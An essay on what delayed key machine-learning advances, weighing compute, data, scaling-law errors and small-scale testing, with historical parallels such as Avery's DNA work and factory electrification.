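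This estimate is much rougher than the one for compute, because no price list exists for varied photographs in 1995. A photo agency might have sold a laboratory a large set. Researchers already had plenty of examples for narrower tasks. Bunyip, for instance, trained on 9 million examples of printed Japanese characters, more than seven times the number of photographs AlexNet used. But researchers lacked a large and varied collection for a problem that most of those working on vision cared about.

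Neither shortage explains the whole delay by itself. If every laboratory in 1995 had had the graphics cards of 2012, AlexNet still could not have been built until the mid-2000s, when the photographs became available. If they had had ImageNet but no better computers, an ordinary laboratory would have had to wait until at least 2004, and more likely until 2007 or later.

### Old methods on new hardware

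Running an almost unchanged method on a much faster machine comes close to an experiment on the effect of hardware alone. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) did this in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* with deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled examples one layer at a time. Published networks of this kind had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and Raina and his colleagues wanted to train networks with 100 million.

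A program for training neural networks ran up to about 70 times faster on a GTX 280 graphics card than a well-optimised version did on a dual-core processor. For a network with 45 million weights, a million training examples took 29 minutes on the card and more than a day on the processor. Training a four-layer network with 100 million weights took about one day instead of several weeks. Researchers could already have waited several weeks for one run, so the main benefit was that they could now make more attempts in a year.

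This speed also depended on how the card was used. When Raina and colleagues used it in the obvious way to multiply two large grids of numbers, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time, and moving data to and from the card took the rest. They had to keep the weights on the card permanently, send the training examples over in large batches and divide the work among hundreds of small cores. They measured only speed, not whether the larger networks were more accurate.

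A year later, Cireşan and colleagues tested accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They used plain backpropagation on fully connected networks, a design from the 1980s, but with more layers and far more units than usual. The same model of graphics card made training 40 times faster. Before each pass, the program slightly stretched, rotated and bent every digit, so the network was almost never trained on the same image twice.

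The best network had 12 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 39 errors. A difference of four digits could easily be luck. More importantly, the plain method did at least as well as the elaborate ones that had replaced it. The result does not quite isolate the effect of better hardware, because the technique for bending the digits dates from 2003.

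By their figures, the best network would take about 190 days to train without the graphics card. Cireşan and colleagues say that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST in the late 1990s, so training it then would have taken more than ten years. But some of their networks got below 1% error in under two hours on the card, which would have been about two months on one of the old processors. A determined researcher in 1998 could therefore have had a good result, though not a record. The large networks that would have shown the method's full strength were impractical to train on a single machine.

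### The 1989 network with later methods and more data

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who later wrote the autoresearch agent, ran the opposite experiment, keeping an old network at roughly its original size and giving it newer methods and more data. The network, from a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, read handwritten postcode digits. It had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, which took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. Karpathy's laptop did the same training in about 90 seconds.

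The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size and guessed a few details that the paper leaves out. His rebuilt network was somewhat more accurate than the one LeCun reported, so the fair comparison is between Karpathy's own versions of the network.

| Version | Training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's reported result, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
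| Karpathy's reconstruction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With later training methods | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| With more data only | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| With later methods and more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The later methods removed about 60% of the errors with no new images. They included shifting the images by a pixel to create extra examples and switching off random units during training. Together they made training take almost four times as long, so the Sun workstation would have needed about 12 days instead of three. For this small task, the computers of 1989 could have supported a much better result, but researchers did not yet know the methods. However, Karpathy had the advantage of knowing which methods had succeeded over the next 33 years, and he watched the test error as he tried them.

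More data alone removed about a third of the errors. Karpathy points out that this adds no computation when the finished network reads a digit, but it does make training longer. His run made 100 passes through 50,000 images, so the network processed 5 million images, counting repeats, compared with 168,000 in the original. That would have taken the original Sun workstation about three months. A laboratory with more images in 1989 would also have needed more computing power to benefit from them.

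After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going further would take a larger network and a faster computer. Krizhevsky's training run for AlexNet used some seven million times as many operations as LeCun's, which used about 6.4 × 10¹⁰. The cause of the delay therefore depends on the result. Better methods could have halved the error on postcodes in 1989, but no method known today would have let LeCun's workstation learn to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

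### The hardware lottery

The calculations so far treat speed as a single quantity that gets cheaper every year. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that the type of machine also matters. She uses *hardware lottery* to mean that a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of whether it is better than other ideas. Her main example is the delayed recognition of deep neural networks.

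She first argues that, from about 1970, general-purpose processors became so much faster every two years that a company had little reason to design a specialised one, because the next ordinary processor would soon catch up. These processors handle varied instructions well, but they can fetch only a little data from memory at a time. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which takes many simple operations that could all run at once. On an ordinary processor, these operations are delayed while data arrives from memory.

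Engineers built parallel machines and neural network chips in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker attributes their failure to the cost of custom silicon and the lack of shared software and of a consumer market to pay for improvements. Many of the machines were also better suited to the logic programming languages then dominant in AI. Graphics cards avoided these problems because people bought millions of them for games. Hooker compares Google's cat network of 2012, which used 16,000 processor cores, with a system that did the same task a year later using two processor cores and four graphics cards.

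The role of games is good evidence for luck, since nobody designed graphics cards to train neural networks. The timing is also consistent with luck. Researchers tried neural networks on the cards in 2004 and 2005, when they still had to express the calculation as a drawing task, and the gains were modest. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program the cards in a language similar to C. The results from Stanford, Cireşan's group and Toronto followed within five years.

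But Hooker goes too far in saying that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors wasn't possible. Suitable hardware existed, though it was expensive. Bunyip ran backpropagation on 196 ordinary processors, each sustaining about three quarters of the best speed that one could reach alone. A decade earlier, GF11, which IBM designed for calculations in particle physics, had also run backpropagation quickly. Bunyip's network had only one layer between input and output, so it did not show that deep networks would train well, but deeper networks use the same kind of multiplication.

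A more basic difficulty is that companies build chips for methods that already look promising. In Hooker's own account of recent years, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers choose operations that they expect customers to need for years. Google's specialised AI chips came after neural networks had succeeded. The neural network chips of the 1990s might have found a market if the networks had been doing something customers would pay for. When an idea and its hardware succeed at the same time, the hardware may be an effect of the idea's success as well as a cause.

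Hardware made for an unrelated purpose gives the better test of the hardware lottery, because the merits of the idea cannot have caused the hardware to be built. Graphics cards meet this condition because they were made for video games, and they support a limited version of the lottery. Without video games, researchers would probably have had to wait several more years for cheap parallel chips, or for someone willing to pay for a large cluster. It is much harder to tell whether some rejected idea would have beaten neural networks on different hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that there is little data for judging this.

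### What could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years?

Karpathy asked this question after his reconstruction and could not name a single thing that would have done it. LeCun would have recognised AlexNet's design and training procedure in 1989. Karpathy gives most of the credit for the leap to thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks larger, built image search and Mechanical Turk, and developed graphics cards and the software to program them. He calls these small improvements the "dark matter" of progress and the work in Toronto the final assembly. His best suggestion is to support the large organisations that keep improving such shared tools and make them available to others.

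James Watt faced a similar problem with his steam engine, which lost pressure because nobody could make a cylinder that fitted the piston closely enough. John Wilkinson solved it by adapting a technique he had developed for boring cannon. Nvidia also developed its cards for a purpose other than neural networks.

A patron in 2002 could have made up for some of these missing tools with money. By the slower of the two price trends, a cluster able to train AlexNet in a month would have cost about $67,000, and ten full-size runs would have taken ten months. Collecting and labelling the photographs would have added a year or two of work, or more without good image search. The whole project might have cost less than a million dollars. But the patron would have had to choose neural networks before there was any result at that scale, while most of the field was moving towards support vector machines,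 a rival way of classifying images.

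## Checking whether a small experiment would have shown the gain

The patron of 2002 would have had to pay for most of the project before seeing a result at full scale. Researchers normally justify a large run with small ones, so they may have delayed pursuing an idea because the small runs showed no benefit, even after computers were fast enough. To check this, we need to know how a method's advantage changes with compute.

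### The gain as a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain is a function, f(C), of the old method's compute, C. The new method matches the old one's result using C/f(C), so a value below 1 means the new method needs more compute.

Two scaling laws are enough to work out f. Suppose the old method's error is E + A × C^(−a) and the new one's is E + B × C^(−b), with the same floor E. The errors are equal when

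A × C^(−a) = B × (C/f)^(−b)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the gain does not depend on C, so one test of any size is enough. If the new method's error falls more steeply, the gain grows as a power of C.

A hypothetical method has a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If f is a power law, its exponent is log₁₀(4/1.1) ÷ 5, or about 0.112, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.29.

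| Compute used by the old method (FLOP) | Gain of the new method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.66 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.85 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 1.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 4 |

A laboratory that runs one test at 10¹⁹ FLOP finds that the new method needs 18% more compute, and drops it. If it runs a second test at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it sees that the disadvantage shrinks as compute grows. Extending a straight line through the two points on a logarithmic plot gives a fourfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. The two tests together use less than 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about three millionths of the compute for a run at 10²⁵.

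However, if each measured gain is off by 5%, in opposite directions, the predicted gain at 10²⁵ could be anywhere from 2.1 to 7.7. The laboratory would still be right to keep the method, but it would know little about how large the gain would be at that scale. It would also be assuming that the line stays straight for another six orders of magnitude.

### Transformers and LSTMs in very small models

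Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025; results revised November 2026) compares transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million weights with LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The researchers trained both on the same collection of web text and tuned the step size separately for each design.

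The transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute than the LSTM's. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 was proportional to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Putting the two exponents into the formula for f gives a gain proportional to C^0.28, which nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The figure of 29 involves some extrapolation, because by the published fit an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, several times more than the largest LSTM run used.

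The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, graphics processors that Nvidia launched in 2017, the year the transformer appeared. This is good evidence that a small test can reveal a difference in slope if it covers several sizes and gives each method a fair chance. Gundlach and colleagues had several years of advice on how to train transformers. But when they undid four later improvements to get closer to the 2017 design, the exponent was still 0.089, so most of the advantage in slope was there from the start.

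A single small test would have understated the transformer's advantage, but it would not have given researchers reason to reject the design. Extending both curves below the measured range suggests that the two designs tie at about 10¹³ FLOP, which a 1999 Pentium III could have done in two or three hours. If that is even roughly right, and someone had had a transformer to test, small experiments could have favoured it long before 2017.

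Gundlach and colleagues also measured smaller changes by removing them one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million weights, a procedure called *ablation*.

| Change to the transformer or its training | Gain at a loss of 5.3 |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
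| Rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula for the units' outputs | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for changing the step size during training | less than 1.05 |

These gains do not simply multiply. Multiplying the individual results implied that undoing four changes at once would remove a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured difference was only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold when the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do far worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Testing changes one at a time and multiplying the results therefore overestimates their combined gain.

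None of the smaller changes seemed to alter the slope much, but the difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would double the gain over seven orders of magnitude.

### A small-scale fit that misled the field

Fitting a curve through several small runs can also give the wrong answer, as happened in 2020 with an influential result. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. At a fixed budget, a model with more weights (N) has to be trained on fewer tokens of text (D).

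Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models and concluded that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.88, or as C^0.73 after correcting for batch size. By the corrected rule, a laboratory with ten times more compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times more text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of about 0.5, so with ten times more compute, model size and the amount of text should both grow by a factor of 3.2. They used this rule to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

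Following the wrong rule became expensive only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues derived the gain from switching to the new one, using a formula that Hoffmann's group had fitted to its own runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They put in the values of N and D that Kaplan's corrected rule recommends for each budget, and asked how little compute would reach the same loss with the best split. Their result gives these values:

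| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from the corrected split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.07 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.01 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend almost the same model, so a direct comparison would have found a negligible difference. The remedy of running two small tests would also have failed, because the gain falls slightly between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP before it starts to rise. This is the clearest example among the cases here of a gain that small experiments would have missed.

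Yet small experiments can find the right rule if they look for the best model size at each budget instead of comparing the two rules' losses. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did this with more than 900 training runs on roughly the scale of Kaplan's. They first reproduced the old result, then corrected one part of the procedure at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

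| Procedure | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching the decline in step size to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning step size and batch size for each model, with no decline | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. Leaving it out of the compute count understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's *warm-up*, the opening phase of training when the step size gradually rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so the smallest models needed extra text to get through it. The batches were also too large for small models, which therefore took only a few hundred steps.

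All three problems affected small models most and faded as models grew. This tilted the curve and made extra text look less valuable at large scale than it was. A flaw that wasted the same percentage of every model's compute would not have changed the exponent.

R², which measures how closely a line follows the points and has a maximum of 1, was 0.999 for the reproduced error and 0.997 for the corrected law, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the error. Extrapolation was a better check. Porian and colleagues used their tuned runs to predict the loss of a model with 901 million weights, trained with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the measured loss fell on the predicted trend. The badly tuned runs did not extrapolate well.

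*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests two reasons why the correction took until 2022. The mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it required many runs that used a lot of compute. The table of gains supports the first reason. The second is weaker, because one of Porian's scaling experiments used only 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the search for good settings used another 2.04 × 10²⁰. Together they used about 1/1,600 of the compute of Chinchilla's own training run. With hindsight, Porian and colleagues could have found similar settings using 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

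Porian and colleagues knew which answer they were trying to explain. But a careful reader could have become suspicious in 2020, because a chart in Kaplan's paper already showed that, at many budgets, the best training run was about as long as the warm-up or shorter. Hoffmann's group got the rule right but attributed Kaplan's error mainly to how the step size declined during training. That turned out to matter little, and a good explanation of the error came two years after the better rule.

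### Adding up a decade of gains

Many of the methods above are minor, so it matters how much of the overall progress came from gains that grow with scale. Researchers including some at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given language-modelling result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild this total from individual changes and reached a factor of 3,360.

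In their reconstruction, moving from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and switching to Chinchilla's rule contributes a further 3.7. Everything else contributes about 2.6. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, and log(352 × 3.7) is 88% of log(3,360), where 3,360 is the total gain. Most of the reconstructed progress therefore came from two changes whose value increased as laboratories used more compute.

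The total relies heavily on extrapolation. The measured runs stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the calculation extends their results to the largest compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes this its main objection to the paper's first version, and adds that the gain might not grow with scale in the same way outside the measured range.

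Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Another reason for caution is that they revised the total, which was 6,930 in the first version of the paper. In all these variations, though, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress.

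Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers, which would reduce the scale-dependent share. They also assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, give a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, one estimating it at 7 for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 for 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but either would increase the scale-dependent share.

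Forethought argues that a scale-dependent idea becomes easier to notice as compute grows, because its advantage can outweigh poor tuning and mistakes in the code. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a very bad version might have been 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good version. Researchers can therefore come to recognise such an idea without becoming more attentive or open-minded.

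### Methods that lose when small

The transformer was ahead even in tiny models, but some other methods now in wide use started out behind. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call a method *compute-dependent* if it helps little or does harm at low compute but gives large gains at higher compute. They tested several methods on language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights, training each for 50,000 steps.

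Two of these methods change attention to save memory or computation. *Multi-query attention* makes a transformer's parallel attention operations share one set of keys and values. In *sparse attention*, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

| Method | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
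| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A laboratory that tested only the smaller model would have rejected both attention methods. Testing the larger model as well would have shown them nearly catching up with the standard design, as in the invented example. But neither method reached a gain of 1, so the figures show only a trend towards parity.

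The table's losses and gains are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both attention methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. If the losses are right, the methods already outperformed the standard design. Either way, they improved with size, but these numbers are too unreliable to extrapolate far.

Sanderson and colleagues label the methods in the other rows *compute-independent*, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so a small test would have exaggerated their value. Two sizes are too few to show whether the decline would continue.

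Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, draws on this work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) to argue that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. The experiments do not establish this, because they did not include the transformer or mixture-of-experts. The case for those two rests on published results from larger models. Gundlach's later runs count against the claim for the transformer, since its steeper slope was visible below 30 million weights.

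The researcher Tom Davidson objected that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments anywhere were close to the largest scale. Josephson replied that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, far more than most outsiders can afford. They can both be right, because a test need not match the size of the final model, but some gains may still show up only in tests that few people can pay for.

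### Datasets and network designs at 10¹⁹ FLOP

Better methods include better training data, which Gundlach's and Sanderson's groups did not test. Patel and Han varied both the training recipe and the data in a comparison that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. They combined publicly known recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), with public datasets from the same years. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP.

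Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. For each new recipe or dataset, they found the least compute needed to match the score of the 2019 version. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives about 44, which is too large a total, as in Gundlach's ablations. Patel and Han's joint estimate is 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores. This shows that the benefits roughly add up in test points, but it doesn't mean that the savings in compute multiply.

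The results are also noisy. A recipe called NeoX beat GPT-2 at every budget except the largest, where it scored lower despite a better loss on held-out text. Patel and Han suspect noise in the tests. They tuned mainly the step size, and think the true uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars. Still, their factor of 3.7 broadly agrees with Gundlach's finding that changes made after the transformer saved little compute in small models.

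Small runs may overstate the gains from better data and understate those from better model design. Patel and Han argue that a small model has little capacity to spare, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large model can learn from worse text with less loss. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large training run would have to repeat many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In that case f falls as C rises, and the laboratory makes the opposite mistake of adopting a method that will not help its large model.

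One of Patel and Han's own datasets may show the same effect in reverse. The Pile, a broad collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older and far smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake it in larger training runs, which would use up OpenWebText's nine billion tokens.

### What small models leave out

Some improvements have no effect on a small model because it does not have the problem they solve. Patel and Han think many new designs mattered mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable at all. In a long run on thousands of chips, the updates to the weights can suddenly become enormous or vanish, and memory can run out. A method that prevents this may not help at 10¹⁹ FLOP but may determine whether a run at 10²⁵ FLOP finishes. Tests at two small scales would not show the gain rising with compute, since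 it would be about 1 (no improvement) in both.

Text length matters for the same reason. Gundlach's models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Patel and Han's processed 2,048, so neither study could measure what a method contributes when a model processes a whole book or a large computer program.

A test can also measure the wrong benefit. Multi-query attention left training speed almost unchanged and made the model very slightly less accurate in the 2019 experiments that introduced it, but it cut the time to produce each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Researchers were slow to adopt it, which Josephson attributes to memory not being a major concern in the small models of the time. A search that kept only changes that lowered the training loss would have discarded it at any scale where it made the loss slightly worse.

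Other methods need a model that is already fairly capable. Reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that leads to a correct answer, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never produces one. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason in this way, or to follow human preferences, would plausibly have been a waste of time, although both became important for models on the scale of GPT-4. Porian and colleagues note a related limit of their work, which predicts loss well but not when most abilities will appear.

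Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described the opposite problem, in which many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Histories of machine learning leave out misleading early results like these.

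## Checking whether the idea had to wait for other advances

Testing a method at several sizes changes only the compute, and an idea can fail at every size because it needs another advance that does not exist yet. Researchers can check for this by listing everything the eventually successful version used that the early version lacked. They can then remove those items from the successful version one at a time and see whether the idea still beats its rival.

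The comparison with the rival is essential because almost any system gets worse when it loses a part. A full test of an idea A and a later advance B needs four training runs: one with neither, one with only A, one with only B and one with both. If A gives a large gain with B and none without it, A had to wait for B. If A's gain is the same either way, B was a separate improvement.

Compute is one of the advances an idea may have to wait for. Cireşan's group trained a 1980s design on a modern graphics card, changing little else, and that was nearly enough for handwritten digits. Money can buy compute early, unlike most other advances, such as a method that nobody has thought of. A rich laboratory can pay now for the computing power that others will have in ten years.

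Removing parts from a system can mislead in two ways. The remaining settings were chosen for the complete system, so the experimenter has to retune them after each removal. And if two parts do the same job, removing either one changes little, so the experimenter has to remove both together to see that the system needed at least one of them.

### Discoveries that nobody could build on

In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues showed that DNA carries hereditary information. When they added DNA from normal pneumonia bacteria to a mutant strain that had lost its protective capsule, some of the mutants regained the ability to make one. Geneticists discussed the result widely but did little with it for eight years. In 1950, twenty essayists surveyed the first half-century of genetics. Only one gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention, and he had doubts about it.

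The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), calls a discovery premature if its implications cannot be connected to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His example is Oswald Avery's 1944 evidence that DNA carries hereditary information. Most chemists then thought that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, which would have left it unable to carry such information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. Two years later, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA enters and most of its protein stays outside. Geneticists could then make sense of Avery's result, and within months they were speculating about a genetic code.

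Stent rejects the common explanation that Avery was too modest to publicise his work. He also argues that scientists can recognise prematurity at the time, without hindsight. His example from his own day was reports that an injection of tissue extract could transfer a trained animal's memory to an untrained one. Few neurophysiologists checked the reports, because nothing known about the brain could explain them. The experiments also proved hard to repeat. A premature claim can therefore be false. According to *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a book about his proposal, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore such claims. That policy prevents a lot of wasted work, but scientists who followed it would also have ignored Avery's findings.

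In another of Stent's cases, the delay had two causes. Between 1914 and 1916, Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solids, with strong experimental evidence. Leading scientists rejected it because it conflicted with the electrical forces that physicists had just discovered in matter. Quantum mechanics removed the conflict in the 1930s, but scientists did not rediscover the theory until the 1950s. The missing advance explains the delay up to the 1930s, and neglect better explains the rest.

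Stent's criterion only partly fits machine learning, because a laboratory can use a better method without understanding it. Late recognition in machine learning more closely resembles cases where a technology works but the surrounding system does not suit it.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The economist Paul David studied such a case in 1990, asking why factories gained so little from electric motors for decades. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) restates and extends his argument.

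In a typical American factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Early electric motors simply replaced the steam engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a Connecticut textile mill where a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts.

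The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, instead of in rows under the shafts. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings and alter one department without stopping the others. Electric motors provided just over half of the power in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. By Devine's figures, output per hour worked rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next.

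A mill owner who tried an electric motor in 1895 and saw only a small saving had measured the saving correctly for that building. Even owners who knew about the better layout often had good reason to wait, because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. Electricity from power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. Machine learning laboratories have less to replace because they can train a new model from scratch, though their chips and software may still suit the old method.

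David and Wright warn against attributing all of the growth in output to electricity, because changes in the labour market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the same period, and by the 1920s hourly industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% faster than prices over about a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

### Training deep networks

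Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the activation function at each layer. Early networks commonly used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, these slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least a million, so the early layers barely learn unless large weights compensate. The signal shrinks even more when inputs are far from zero, because the sigmoid is almost flat there.

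By 2015 researchers had several remedies. *Rectified linear units*, which became popular after a 2010 paper, output max(x, 0), which has a slope of 1 for every positive input. Careful *initialisation* chooses the random starting weights so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. Without it, a signal that loses 20% at each layer falls to about 1% of its size after 20 layers. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling the input to each unit during training:

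y = γ × (x − mean) ÷ (standard deviation) + β

The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of examples. The network learns γ and β, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. Ioffe and Szegedy tested this on a version of Inception, a Google image network, which classified images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

| Version of the network | Best accuracy | Training steps to reach 72.2% |
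|---|---|---|
| Rectified units | 72.2% | 31.0 million |
| Rectified units, step size five times larger | training broke down | never |
| Rectified units, normalisation | 72.7% | 13.3 million |
| Rectified units, normalisation, larger step size and other adjustments | 73.0% | 2.1 million |
| Sigmoid units | 0.1%, the same as guessing | never |
| Sigmoid units, normalisation, larger step size and other adjustments | 69.8% | never |

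Normalisation and the accompanying changes raised the sigmoid network's accuracy by about 70 points but the rectified network's by less than one. Someone who removed only the normalisation or only the rectified units from the network that reached 73.0% would see a small loss in accuracy, and might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would reduce accuracy to chance. A network this deep therefore needed some remedy for the shrinking signal, but more than one would work. AlexNet, for example, used rectified units three years before batch normalisation existed. More careful starting weights might also have fixed the plain sigmoid network.

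The larger step size, by contrast, made training fail without normalisation, but was one of the changes that together made the normalised network train almost 15 times faster than the original. A researcher who tried the larger step size first would have rejected it, and would have discovered its value only by trying it again after adding normalisation.

None of these remedies needed new hardware. LeCun's 1989 workstation could have computed max(x, 0) more easily than a sigmoid. The missing parts were also ideas, each discovered after a delay of its own, and small, fast experiments could have tested them.

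### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides how much to use each one. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the approach in 1991. For an input x, the output is

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ is the output of expert i and Gᵢ is the weight the gate gives it. In a 1994 version by Jordan and Jacobs, every expert got some weight, so every expert had to run and adding experts made the model slower. Modern versions set most of the weights to zero and skip those experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

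*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made such skipping work at large scale and described what had held it back. Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program. They also work efficiently only on large batches, which the gate splits up. With 1,024 words in a batch, 256 experts and four experts per word, each expert averages 16 words. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the batches from all their machines, so 16 machines would give each expert an average of 256 words.

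"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017) made each expert large enough to do thousands of operations for every number sent between chips, because the connections were slow. It also had to penalise uneven use of the experts, because otherwise the gate that chose between them favoured a few, which then learned faster and were chosen even more often. Data had been another obstacle, since earlier work on skipping parts of a network had used at most 600,000 images, probably too few to train billions of weights.

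On a collection of 829 million words, a model with 4.3 billion weights slightly outperformed the best published network after the same number of passes through the text. Not counting the first and last layers, it used 6% as much arithmetic per word. But it needed about 13% as many card-hours, training for 15 hours on 16 graphics cards, compared with 59 hours on 32 similar cards for the older network.

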